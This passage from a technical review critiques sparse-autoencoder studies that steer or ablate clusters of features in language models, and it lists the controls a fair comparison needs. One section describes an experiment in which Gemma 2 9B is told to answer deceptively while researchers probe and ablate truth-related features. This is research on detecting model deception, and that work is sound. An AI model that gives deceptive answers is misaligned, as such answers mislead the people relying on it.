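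The results for relations are the least certain. Clusters succeeded in 56 of the 60 cases and single features in about 50. But the test covers only three relations, so it compares three clusters with three features, and one poor choice of feature could account for the whole gap.

The clusters also perform best overall on country facts. On verb transformation, they succeed in only 19–48% of cases and often make the model produce nonsense, so a single feature might do as well or better. Deng and colleagues did not run the single-feature test on that task or on translation, so their experiments don't show whether it would.

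The steering strength matters a great deal too. For changing the country with whole clusters, the success rates were:

| Strength, as a fraction of each feature's maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87% | 96% | 84% | 54% | 22% |

The clusters' reported 96% success rate is for the best of 20 strengths, chosen on the same prompts used to measure success. At a strength of 0.20, the clusters did far worse than the single features, which succeeded 83% of the time. The paper reports no similar search over strengths for single features. If it raised them by the same fraction of their maximum as the features in the clusters, the comparison favoured the clusters, because raising dozens of features by a tenth of their maximums pushes the model much more than raising one feature by a tenth of its maximum.

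One strength may not suit every feature either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B need different amounts of steering to produce the same effect on behaviour. The positions of neighbouring decoder directions partly predict these differences, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. A fair test would tune the strength separately for each country's feature on one set of prompts and measure its success on another.

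The feature with the largest ablation effect may not be the best one to amplify. Ablation shows how much the model relies on a feature when its concept is in the prompt, whereas steering needs a feature that can introduce a concept the prompt lacks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour were not the most effective for steering either. Choosing by ablation is better than choosing by correlation, but the surest way to find the strongest single-feature baseline is to amplify several candidates and compare the results.

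A single feature also acts in only one layer. Because the residual stream carries information forward, SAEs in successive layers often have nearly the same feature. The rule that links features between layers will tend to put these copies in one cluster. Some of the clusters' advantage may therefore come from repeating one intervention in many layers rather than from combining different aspects of a concept. Steering with the best single feature and its closest counterparts in the other layers would separate these two effects.

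Deng and colleagues selected clusters by hand, which is a smaller problem for this comparison than for the success rates. They picked country clusters whose ablation changed the answer as expected, which favours clusters that will steer well, and they varied how they combined clusters between tasks according to what worked best. If they took each single feature from within the chosen cluster, the feature benefited from the same selection. For future work, they propose an automatic rule that would rank clusters by KL divergence and keep what the most influential ones share across prompts.

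The two interventions differ most in the number of features they change, which is one for the single feature and dozens for the cluster. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a control with as many features as the cluster, whether a random set or the features with the largest individual effects. The comparison therefore shows that a cluster can steer better than one particular feature, but not how much of the benefit comes from grouping features by co-activation and how much from changing more of them.

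### Side effects on other questions

A cluster that steers better could also disturb more of the model. Deng and colleagues ablated the clusters from each task and measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks. They left out questions that overlapped with the ablated clusters when both came from the same task.

| Clusters ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
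| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country clusters look specific. Removing them did not lower accuracy on questions about other countries and lowered it only a little on translation, where some overlap is plausible because countries and languages are related. Removing the translation clusters lowered accuracy mainly on other translations. The clusters for different languages share a few features, so removing one cluster can affect the others.

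Removing a verb's clusters also impaired the model on unrelated questions, causing it to miss more than a quarter of those about countries. When steering failed to change a verb relation, the model gave nonsense in 98 of 127 cases, such as repeated words or fragments of computer code. The verb clusters therefore seem to include features that the model needs to produce answers in general.

Accuracy can miss side effects. If an ablation lowered the probability of a correct answer from 97% to 50%, the model would usually still give that answer, and accuracy would stay at 100%. The three tasks also share a short question-and-answer format, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary text. The table covers only ablation, although amplifying a cluster could do more damage. Most importantly for the comparison, Deng and colleagues did not run this test on single features, which might steer successfully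 less often but leave other answers more intact.

### A larger model, transcoders and the reconstruction error

Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a second model from the same family. The clusters again stayed similar across prompts, and steering succeeded in 93% of cases for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both. They did not repeat the single-feature comparison, so it is unknown whether the advantage of clusters grows or shrinks with model size.

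The method worked much less well on *transcoders*. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the input to a layer's multilayer perceptron and uses sparse features to imitate the perceptron's output. Deng and colleagues tried to change the target language of a translation with clusters of transcoder features. They lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7, skipped the density filter, and used only the features unique to each language because the clusters overlapped heavily. Steering succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAE clusters on the same kind of change.

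They found influential clusters for only seven of the eleven words. On some prompts, ablating essentially all the most active transcoder features did not change the answer. They attribute this at least partly to the reconstruction error, the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to imitate, which may have carried the information needed for the answer. Their clusters did contain the language features that another group had selected by hand, so they had found some of the right features even though steering with them often failed.

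This failure raises a doubt about the main results, because the SAE experiments pass on only the edited reconstruction at every layer and discard the reconstruction error. Any information about China that the SAE missed can then no longer move the answer back to Beijing, so steering may be easier than in the intact model. The reconstructions evidently don't ruin the model's performance by themselves, since ablating the country clusters left accuracy on verbs at 100%. But those questions are easy, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model behaves normally.

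*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) avoids this side effect by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions, using SAEs from the same collection. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, separate the effects of steering from those of reconstruction and compare interventions that shift the output distribution by the same amount. For the countries, this would mean strengthening the single Nigeria feature until it shifted the output distribution as much as the whole cluster did, then checking which of the two produced "Abuja" more often.

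## What happens when clusters within a single layer are removed?

The clusters studied by Deng and colleagues may owe their effect to repeating one change at several layers. This cannot explain the effect of a cluster within a single layer. Two researchers have tested single-layer clusters, and their results seem to conflict. In 2026, Blackwell reported that removing a cluster changed a fine-tuned model's output far more than removing the best single feature. In 2024, Parsons found that suppressing several features from one cluster did no more harm than suppressing the same number from different clusters. Blackwell published in a newsletter and Parsons on a personal website, and neither study has been peer reviewed.

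### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Blackwell and a collaborator, John Holman, started from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes them and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to some of the weight matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix and α is a fixed scaling factor. The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The *rank*, r, is small, so A and B have few weights. A 3,000 × 3,000 matrix has 9 million weights, but at rank 16, A and B together have 2·3,000·16 = 96,000, about 1% as many. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 for Gemma 2 9B, each between 0.05% and 0.39% of the model's size. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell used rank 16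 for a later series of Llama models, corrected only the attention weights and trained for 50 steps.

Results for LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

SAEs trained on the original model may also miss what an adapter adds. Prasanth K took the difference between the fine-tuned and the original activations and passed it through public SAEs for Gemma. At every layer and rank tested, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference. New SAEs trained on such differences cut the error by 46–86%. The public SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to reconstruct whole activations, but the result is still a reason to train new dictionaries for a fine-tuned model, as Blackwell did.

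### Fine-tuning features that do nothing

Blackwell first trained one SAE on the original model's activations and another on the fine-tuned model's. Reconstructing a model's activations with the other model's SAE gave about five times the error of using its own, and the error was higher on all 779 passages. At layer 22 of 28, the ratio was 6.86 for archaic translations of Marcus Aurelius and 4.35 for modern commentary, so archaic style cannot be the only thing that fine-tuning changed.

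The next step used a *crosscoder*, an SAE trained on two models at once. It has one list of features, but each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model. This separates features that both models share from features with a substantial direction in only one of them, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes. In layer 22, Blackwell found 271 shared features and 15 "LoRA-specific" features, which fired almost exclusively on the fine-tuned model.

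Several of the 15 features had an obvious meaning. One promoted halves of contractions, such as "shouldn" and "isn", and seemed to track the translations' tendency to use "do not" instead of "don't". Ablating it hardly changed the model's predictions, and the same was true of 12 others, so only two of the 15 had a meaningful effect. Of the six LoRA-specific features in layer 16, three had an effect according to Blackwell's first account and four according to the later one.

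An independent experiment had a similar outcome. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version tuned for mathematics using reinforcement learning with LoRA. Features specific to the tuned model reappeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder from other random starting points. But in 100 paired ablations, removing these features did not harm performance on the task more specifically than a random change of the same magnitude did.

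The LoRA-specific features have little effect, and Blackwell argues that the change in behaviour comes instead from shared features, which fire at different strengths after fine-tuning. In layer 22, 78% of the modern passages activate none of the 15 LoRA-specific features, yet their reconstruction gap is still nearly five. LoRA-specific features explain about 35% of the variation in the gap, and Blackwell attributes the other 65% to shared features. This overstates the shared features' contribution, because the unexplained variation also includes noise and any causes the calculation left out.

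Among the shared features, 70% of those that fired mainly on archaic text became weaker, as did 82% of those that fired mainly on modern text. Blackwell describes this as a coordinated adjustment of hundreds of features, but it could have a single cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that in many cases LoRA essentially adds one constant vector to the activations. If that happened here, each shared feature would become stronger or weaker depending on how its encoder direction lines up with that vector. They studied models that draw conclusions from facts scattered through the training data, so the finding may not extend to style.

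Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, also found evidence that narrow training shifts activations in a consistent way, with biases strong enough to reveal what a model had been trained on. A post on the same work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, adds that mixing in unrelated chat data weakens these biases, and that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic case studies for broader training. If Blackwell's models contain such a bias, a large cluster might have a large effect because it contains more of the bias, regardless of the theme its passages share.

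### Tight and loose clusters

The Stoic clusters described earlier divide the 211 shared features of layer 16. Blackwell sorted them into two types using the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of a cluster's variance, divided by the number of features in the cluster. A low ratio means the features rise and fall nearly together.

The 11-feature cluster for core Stoic doctrine needs three components, a ratio of 3/11, or 0.27, and its first component alone covers 86%. A 14-feature cluster in layer 22 is similar, with a ratio of 0.21. Blackwell calls such clusters tight circuits and suggests that each represents a narrow theme with a lot of redundancy. The large clusters have high ratios, and Blackwell calls them loose coalitions, in which many features contribute semi-independently to a broad theme.

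The advertising model has the same two types of cluster. Among its shared features in layer 22, one cluster of seven features is tight and the other four clusters are loose, with ratios of 0.50–0.63. Among the 81 features that fire only in the fine-tuned model, three of five clusters are tight. Blackwell concludes that fine-tuning produces tight clusters when it creates features and loose ones when it reuses them.

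The makeup of the corpus could explain part of this more simply, since it contains 100 passages in each of 12 sharply different styles. Suppose one feature responds to emoji and another to rhyme, and both occur only in the children's advertisements. The two features will be inactive on the other 1,100 passages and active on many of the same 100, so they will look tightly linked even if they have nothing else in common. Features that respond to only one or two styles should form tight clusters in this corpus almost automatically, which would also explain why their silhouette score is 0.439, far above the 0.061 for the shared features.

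The clusters of shared features are barely separated. Those of the Marcus Aurelius model are only slightly better separated, scoring 0.119 in layer 22 and less in layer 16. A different random start for k-means might therefore have moved many features between clusters, so it is unclear whether the effects below are specific to these groupings.

### How much stronger are the clusters?

Blackwell reports each cluster's effect as a "delta" but gives no formula. For single features, the delta was the change in the model's predictions after ablation. The cluster deltas could be changes in a logit, a log-probability or the model's loss. They cannot be KL divergences, because some of the averages are negative, or changes in probability, because the largest is above 1. If they are changes in log-probability, a delta of 1.449 changes a token's probability about 4.3-fold, and one of 0.207 changes it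 about 1.2-fold.

These are the results for layer 16. The last column, which is not Blackwell's, divides each peak by the number of features.

| What was set to zero | Features | Peak delta | Peak per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and impermanence | 81 | 1.449 | 0.018 |
| Practical ethics and exemplary figures | 59 | 1.301 | 0.022 |
| Cosmology and government | 52 | 0.563 | 0.011 |
| Cluster without a stated theme | 8 | 0.191 | 0.024 |
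| Strongest LoRA-specific feature | 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

Blackwell concludes that clusters produce effects "an order of magnitude beyond what individual features achieve". However, the 81-feature cluster in the last row has only 7 times the effect of the single feature in the first, so its effect per feature is less than a tenth as large. Of the four clusters, the eight-feature one, which Blackwell classes as inert, has the largest per-feature effect. These per-feature figures are crude because some members may be inactive on the passage where the peak occurs, but the table provides no evidence that being in a larger cluster strengthens a feature's effect.

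The single feature is also the wrong comparison for these clusters because it is LoRA-specific, whereas the clusters contain only shared features. Blackwell reports no ablations of individual shared features, so one member of the 81-feature cluster might have a delta of 1 by itself, in which case the other 80 would add little. Blackwell plans to remove members one at a time to find the smallest set that preserves the effect, which would also show whether a single member is enough.

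Another problem is that a peak is the largest effect on any passage, so it tends to grow with the number of passages tested. If effects followed a bell curve, the largest of 15 would be about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 779 would be about 3.2 above it. The strongest single feature fired on 276 passages and the eight-feature cluster on 15. A cluster of 81 features probably had more chances than either to produce an extreme value.

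The strongest shared cluster in the advertising model has 134 features and a peak effect of 0.65, but its mean effect is only 0.006. An effect of 0.65 on fewer than one passage in 100, with no effect on the rest, would produce that mean. Large effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, and only the spread of the deltas would distinguish the two cases. Blackwell gives no means for the large clusters in layer 16, so it is unknown whether their peaks are equally exceptional.

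The advertising results also depend on a dictionary of 12,000 features trained on only 2,400 activation vectors, or one vector for every five features. With more features than vectors, an SAE could give each training vector its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly without learning anything general. This SAE did not do that, since only 664 features fired on the evaluation passages, and the difference between the original and fine-tuned models persisted on text the adapter had never seen. Blackwell considers a ratio of five features to one vector well within the reliable range, and the Marcus Aurelius dictionary had an even higher ratio. But a feature learned from a few dozen vectors may reflect chance details of those passages, and Blackwell does not report whether a second training run produces the same clusters.

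The most important control missing from the cluster comparison is an ablation of a random set of 81 shared features. Blackwell used a similar control in a later experiment, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. Moving features that a crosscoder had identified back towards their original values partly undid the change in the model's output. Neither moving an equal number of random features nor adding noise of matching magnitude had this effect. The choice of features therefore mattered in that model, but the experiment did not involve co-activation clusters.

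### Clusters that fire without changing the output

In each analysis, Blackwell also found a cluster that fired clearly on some passages but seemed to have no effect when removed:

| Model and layer | Features | Mean delta | Peak delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Aurelius, layer 16 | 8 | −0.003 | 0.191 |
| Marcus Aurelius, layer 22 | not given | not given | 0.082 |
| Advertising, layer 22, shared features | 7 | −0.002 | not given |
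| Advertising, layer 22, LoRA-specific features | 11 | −0.007 | 0.008 |

The last cluster is the most convincing example. Its features vary almost entirely together, with 97% of their variance on one component, and its peak is negligible too. The first cluster is doubtful because its peak is close to the delta of the strongest single feature, which Blackwell counts as a real effect. A mean near zero could also result from effects that help on some passages and hurt on others, cancelling out. The average absolute delta would show whether this happened.

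A tight cluster can therefore look like a well-defined mechanism but be a by-product of training. A reader of the newsletter suggested that the inert clusters might lower the probability of runner-up tokens, which a test focused on the chosen token would miss. Blackwell agreed that the tests cover only the effects they measured, and suspects that training, like natural selection, leaves behind structures that have no function.

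Blackwell later saw a similar mismatch between whole models. Among four 70-billion-parameter models, the one fine-tuned on advertising had the largest internal change (a peak reconstruction gap of 340) but the smallest change in output (a KL divergence of 0.478 from the original model). The Alpaca model had the smallest gap (39.8) and the largest output change (1.41). The rank correlation between internal and output change was −0.80, but four models are too few to establish a trend, because random rankings would give a correlation at least this negative one time in six.

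### Parsons's comparison of equal-sized sets

Unlike Blackwell's comparison, Parsons's kept the number of features equal. The study was the final project for an introductory AI alignment course and cost less than $10 in computing time. Parsons used a list of the highest-paid athletes to write prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". GPT-2 Small ranked the correct sport first on 57% of the prompts, and Parsons used only those prompts in the main tests.

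Parsons calculated the attribution of each feature in a public SAE for layer 7 to the logit difference between the correct sport and a wrong one. Parsons linked two features if their attributions had a correlation of at least 0.7 across the prompts, and an algorithm then merged features into groups with many links inside and few between them. This method groups features that contribute to the answer on the same prompts, which may not be the features that fire most strongly together. Four groups had ten or more features.

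The calculation covered only the 175 features with a non-zero attribution on every prompt. This rule kept the table of correlations manageable, but it probably removed the most interesting features. A feature that fired only for basketball players would have an attribution of zero on a prompt about a tennis player, so it could not appear in any cluster. The remaining features were active for every sport, and may have had more to do with the wording of the prompt than with recalling the answer.

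Parsons then steered sets of one to four features in the negative direction, drawing each set from either a single cluster or several. If a cluster is a functional unit, disturbing several of its members should do more harm than spreading the same disturbance over several clusters. Parsons saw no difference between the two kinds of set in their effect on the probability of the correct sport at steering strengths of 1, 10 or 30. None of the four clusters stood out when Parsons plotted them separately.

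Only the middle of the three strengths was a useful test. Parsons's fitted lines for a separate experiment on single features give the probability of the correct sport, for a feature without links, as 0.35 at a strength of 1, 0.31 at 10 and 0.015 at 30. A strength of 1 therefore had almost no effect, and a strength of 30 left the probability so low that one kind of set could hardly reduce it further than the other. Parsons also compared the sets by looking at plots, without a statistical test or a margin of error, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

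Parsons suggests that a *Hydra effect*, in which other parts of a model compensate when one part stops working, might explain the result. Each cluster had at least ten features and Parsons steered at most four, so the remaining features might have compensated. Parsons did not test for this. A more ordinary possibility is that pushing features far below zero damages the model generally, and that equal pushes do about equal damage wherever the features come from.

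A feature's *betweenness*, which is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others in the network, did predict the damage from steering it alone. At a strength of 10, betweenness explained 15% of the variation in damage, while the number of links explained 3%. The relationship with betweenness was statistically significant at three of eight strengths. Parsons takes this as strong support for the idea that features with high betweenness matter more, but cautions that it is a single result from a small study.

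A study of one simple task in one small model can refute the claim that features from the same cluster always do more harm together, but it can't show that grouping never matters, particularly with these 175 features. It also doesn't contradict Blackwell's measurements, because Blackwell compared 81 features with one, while Parsons compared sets of equal size. Parsons also found that steering more features did more harm at a strength of 10.

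When Parsons divided the strength by the number of features, the pattern reversed, and steering more features did less harm. The distance the activation moves could explain both results. If four features have perpendicular directions of length 1, pushing each by 10 moves the activation by 10·√4 = 20, twice as far as pushing one feature by 10. Pushing each of the four by 10/4 = 2.5 moves it by 5, half as far as pushing one feature by 10.

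## Is a cluster's larger effect due only to its size?

Removing more features usually removes more of the activation, so a cluster will tend to have a larger effect than any one of its members, even if its members were picked at random. This weakens both comparisons that seemed to favour clusters. Deng and colleagues report a 96% success rate for whole clusters against 83% for single features, and Blackwell compares 81 features with one.

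Suppose a researcher ablates a cluster of ten features that supports a model's correct answer, then ablates three other sets of features on the same prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ablated | Drop in the correct answer's logit | Cluster's drop divided by this drop |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster of ten | 2.0 | 1 |
| The best single feature | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ten random features of similar activity | 1.0 | 2 |
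| The ten individually strongest features | 2.6 | 0.77 |

The cluster's effect is four times that of the best single feature, but many sets of ten would also have a larger effect than that feature, since even the random set's effect is twice as large. The cluster's effect is also twice that of the random set, which is better evidence because it shows that the clustering rule selects features that matter more than most. The ten strongest features have a larger effect than the cluster, though, so ranking features individually is the better method if the only goal is a large effect.

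### What a fair control has to match

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same number of features | The cluster wins because it has more members. |
| Same density and activation strength | The cluster wins because its members are active on the test prompts and the control's are not. |
| Same length of removed vector | The cluster wins because ablating it moves the activation further. |
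| Same layers | The cluster wins because it acts in more layers, or in layers where any change matters more. |
| The k individually strongest features | Ranking features one by one would have found an equally good set. |
| Test prompts not used for selection | The cluster fits accidents of the prompts on which someone chose it. |

A random control set with the same number of features as the cluster can be inactive on most tokens. In an SAE with 16,384 features, of which 80 are active on an average token, a random set of ten has an active member on only about 5% of tokens, so ablating it does nothing on the other 95%. The control features should therefore be about as active as the cluster's, preferably on the test prompts themselves.

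Density also matters because features for common words can have larger effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to a single word and its variants. The word's logit fell by an average of 0.220 for function words, such as "the", and 0.063 for ordinary nouns. A cluster with many function-word features could therefore have a larger effect than a random set of mostly noun features, even if the cluster had no theme. The effects also differed between families of SAEs, so the control features should come from the same SAE as the cluster.

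Even a set with the same number of features and the same activation strengths can remove a much shorter vector. If the decoder directions have length 1, the length of the removed vector is

√(Σ f_i² + Σ f_i·f_j·cos(d_i, d_j))

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Ten perpendicular features, each with an activation of 5, give √250 = 15.8. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the length is √(250 + 1,125) = 37.1, more than twice as much. This could easily happen with a co-activation cluster, since features that fire together tend to have related directions.

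Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, build a control by adding features in random order until the removed vector is about as long as the one from the set under test. This control may need more features than the set has, so it complements the equal-number control but cannot replace it.

For clusters that span several layers, the control needs the same number of features in each layer as the cluster has. Researchers have also used layer-matched random sets to test supernodes, groups of features that seem to play the same role on a prompt.

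Selecting clusters by their effects on the test prompts biases the comparison with random sets, even when the sets are the same size. Deng and colleagues kept only the few of their 70 or so clusters per prompt that had the clearest effects. Even if all 70 had the same true effect, chance would make some look stronger, and an unselected random set doesn't have this advantage. To correct for this, a researcher can either test the chosen cluster on new prompts or draw 70 random sets and keep the best one in the same way.

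Work on *circuits*, subnetworks that researchers believe carry out a task, shows that scores can mislead when they are not checked on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size by their faithfulness, meaning how closely each reproduces the full model's behaviour. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on held-out prompts, even when both tests used the same kind of intervention. Some of these reversals occurred between circuits that differed substantially in performance, so near-ties do not explain all of them.

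Comparing a cluster with one random set is not enough, because that set's effect might be unusually weak. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compares a circuit with many random ones and counts how often the circuit does better. For clusters, the hypothesis to reject might be that the cluster has a larger effect than at most 90% of random sets. If that were true, the cluster would beat 20 out of 20 random sets with a probability of up to 0.9²⁰ = 12%, which is too high to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. The cluster would have to beat 29 out of 29 to bring the probability below 5%.

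Shi and colleagues also point out that the choice of random circuits determines how hard the test is. For a cluster, random sets from the whole dictionary are easy to beat, while sets of equally active features from the same layers are much harder.

### Effect per feature and specificity

In the worked example, the effect per feature is 0.20 for the cluster, 0.50 for the best single feature, 0.10 for the random set and 0.26 for the ten strongest features.

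The effect per feature is useful for comparing sets of different sizes. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises actions from the SAE features of a video model. With a standard SAE, removing the 50 features to which the classifier gave the most weight lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. With an SAE trained to keep the same features active across consecutive frames, removing only ten lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. Removing the smaller set therefore lowered accuracy more in total, and about 17 times as much per feature. These tests show which features the classifier relies on, but not how the video model uses them.

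Effect per feature is a poor basis for choosing between a cluster and a single feature. The best single feature will usually have a higher score, because the cluster's average includes weaker members, some of which may contribute nothing. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in two published circuits, where removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model. Counting only the members that are active on the prompt gives a fairer average.

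Specificity can reverse the ranking in the worked example. Suppose that ablating the cluster also lowers the correct logits on unrelated questions by 0.2 on average, while ablating the ten strongest features lowers them by 1.3. The intended effect is then ten times the side effect for the cluster, but only twice the side effect for the strongest features. Some of those features might contribute to every answer the model gives. The cluster would therefore be the better explanation of this answer, despite its smaller effect. A study should report both effects as well as their ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the side effect is close to zero.

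### Nine features for an in-context task

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these controls to study *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In one task, the prompt gives labels to pairs of trigger words. For example, a list containing both "produce" and "smell" has the label "find". Gemma 2 2B then has to label a new list that contains one of these pairs among unrelated words.

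For each of four tasks, the researchers built 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, each with its own template, demonstrations or labels. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so its accuracy without ablation is 100%. They then selected every layer-12 feature that was active just before the answer in at least 90% of all examples and, within at least 90% of the families, in at least 90% of the queries. This rule favours features associated with the task over those associated with particular words.

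They ablated each set at the last position of the prompt and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets with the same number of features and similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows the results for a TopK SAE, a design that keeps only the largest activations. The last column is the accuracy lost divided by the number of features.

| Task | Features | Accuracy without the chosen set | Accuracy without a random set | Points lost per chosen feature |
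|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a repeated pattern | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 7.0 |
| Label a word list | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% | 9.1 |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% | 2.4 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% | 1.9 |

For the word lists, removing the nine chosen features lowered accuracy by 81.6 points, while removing the random sets lowered it by 6.4 on average. Removing nine comparably active features therefore accounts for only about 8% of the effect. Hoang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other SAE designs, ReLU and Matryoshka Batch TopK. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, accuracy without the chosen set was at least four standard deviations below the average for the random sets. The weakest case was pattern copying with the ReLU SAE, where removing the chosen features lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and removing the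 random ones lowered it by 1.7.

The number of features removed also did not reliably predict the effect across SAEs. For the invented categories, removing 78 ReLU features caused a drop of 28.7 points, while removing 20 Matryoshka features caused a drop of 82.1.

The match between chosen and random sets can't be exact. Since the rule selected every feature that met the thresholds, each control feature must have missed at least one of them and may have been slightly less active on the task. Hoang and colleagues also matched the strength of the features but not the length of the vector they jointly remove. These differences might explain part of the 75-point gap, but probably not most of it.

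It is less clear what the nine word-list features do. Four of them are also among the five pattern-copying features (40% of the two sets' combined members). These four may serve in-context learning in general, or something even broader, such as producing an answer at the end of a prompt. The accuracies cover only the task each set came from, so they don't measure whether a set is specific to its task. Hoang and colleagues also caution that the results don't show that every member of a set is necessary.

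The rule for choosing the features doesn't use co-activation. The chosen features fire together because each fires nearly all the time on this task, so their co-activation might be no higher than expected by chance.

### Sixteen features for a truth probe

Hoang and colleagues did not compare their sets with others chosen by a sensible rule, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They also built a linear *probe*, a direction in the model's layer-20 activations that separates true statements from false ones.

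The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's decoder direction lines up with the probe, and once by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" is to the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then took 16 features near the top of both rankings and compared them with sets of 16 chosen in other ways.

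| Ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 features with the highest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The random set is the least informative control because Tiwari and colleagues matched only its number of features, so most of them were probably inactive on the test statements. The 16 features closest to the probe are a much stronger control, because someone looking for truth-related features might well have chosen them. Removing the features high on both rankings changed nearly twice as many answers as removing those 16, although the vector removed was less than half as long (5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9%). A larger disturbance therefore can't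 explain their larger effect.

Removing features chosen by alignment and activation together changed even more answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction. Part of their advantage over the features high on both rankings may come from removing a longer vector, since the selection rule favours strongly active features.

Tiwari and colleagues also repeated the test with statements they had not used to build the probe or rank the features. In sets of 28, features high on both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and features high only on the probe ranking changed 8.5%. In the earlier test, the figures were 10.5% and 5.9% across five resamples with sets of 23. Features high on both rankings had the larger effect in both tests, but the ratio between the two effects fell from 1.8 to 1.4 on the new statements.

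After the ablations, every output was still "True" or "False", so the model wasn't simply broken. But its accuracy on 800 test statements fell from 40% to 33%. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12.1%, compared with 4.4% of "False" answers). The difference may be because some of the 16 features simply promote the word "True", which would give them a high gradient whether or not they represent truth.

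Removing more of the features high on both rankings did not always change more answers:

| Features removed | 16 | 54 | 96 | 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 13% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| Percentage points per feature | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier change. A cluster of 126 features could therefore look weak even if it contained a very effective set of 96. Comparing two methods at only one size would also be misleading, since the other method might do better at a different size.

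*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, accounts for size by testing each method at several circuit sizes. It plots faithfulness, here the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, against size, and computes two scores from the curve. The area under the curve is higher when circuits perform well, and the area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model's behaviour. A researcher could similarly remove a cluster's members in steps, from most to least active, do the same with the control set, and compare the areas under the two curves.

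### When the strongest features do just as well

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same features when it writes out its reasoning as when it answers directly. Across five models and four sets of questions, they recorded which features were active at the answer position in each case, then ablated the features active in both cases while the model answered directly. They also included a baseline that changes how their other controls can be interpreted.

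For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the answer by 0.97. Ablating the same number of the most active features, which can be found without looking at the written reasoning, lowered it by 0.94. The effect was much smaller for random features: 0.18 for an equal number drawn from the rest of those active in the direct answer, and 0.14 for a random set matched for vector length. Comparing the shared features only with random ones could therefore overstate the importance of being shared.

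Wang and colleagues treat the effect of the most active features as an upper bound and consider it a success that the shared features come close to it. But the shared features may come close because the two sets largely overlap. Strongly active features are more likely to be active in both cases, so the shared set may consist mostly of them. Reporting how many features the two sets have in common would help decide between these interpretations.

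The random controls may also be too small for some models. For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the features active in the two cases had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.61. If both cases activate the same number of features, about 76% of those active in the direct answer are shared. The remaining 24% are too few to form a random set as large as the shared one, and probably can't form one of equal length.

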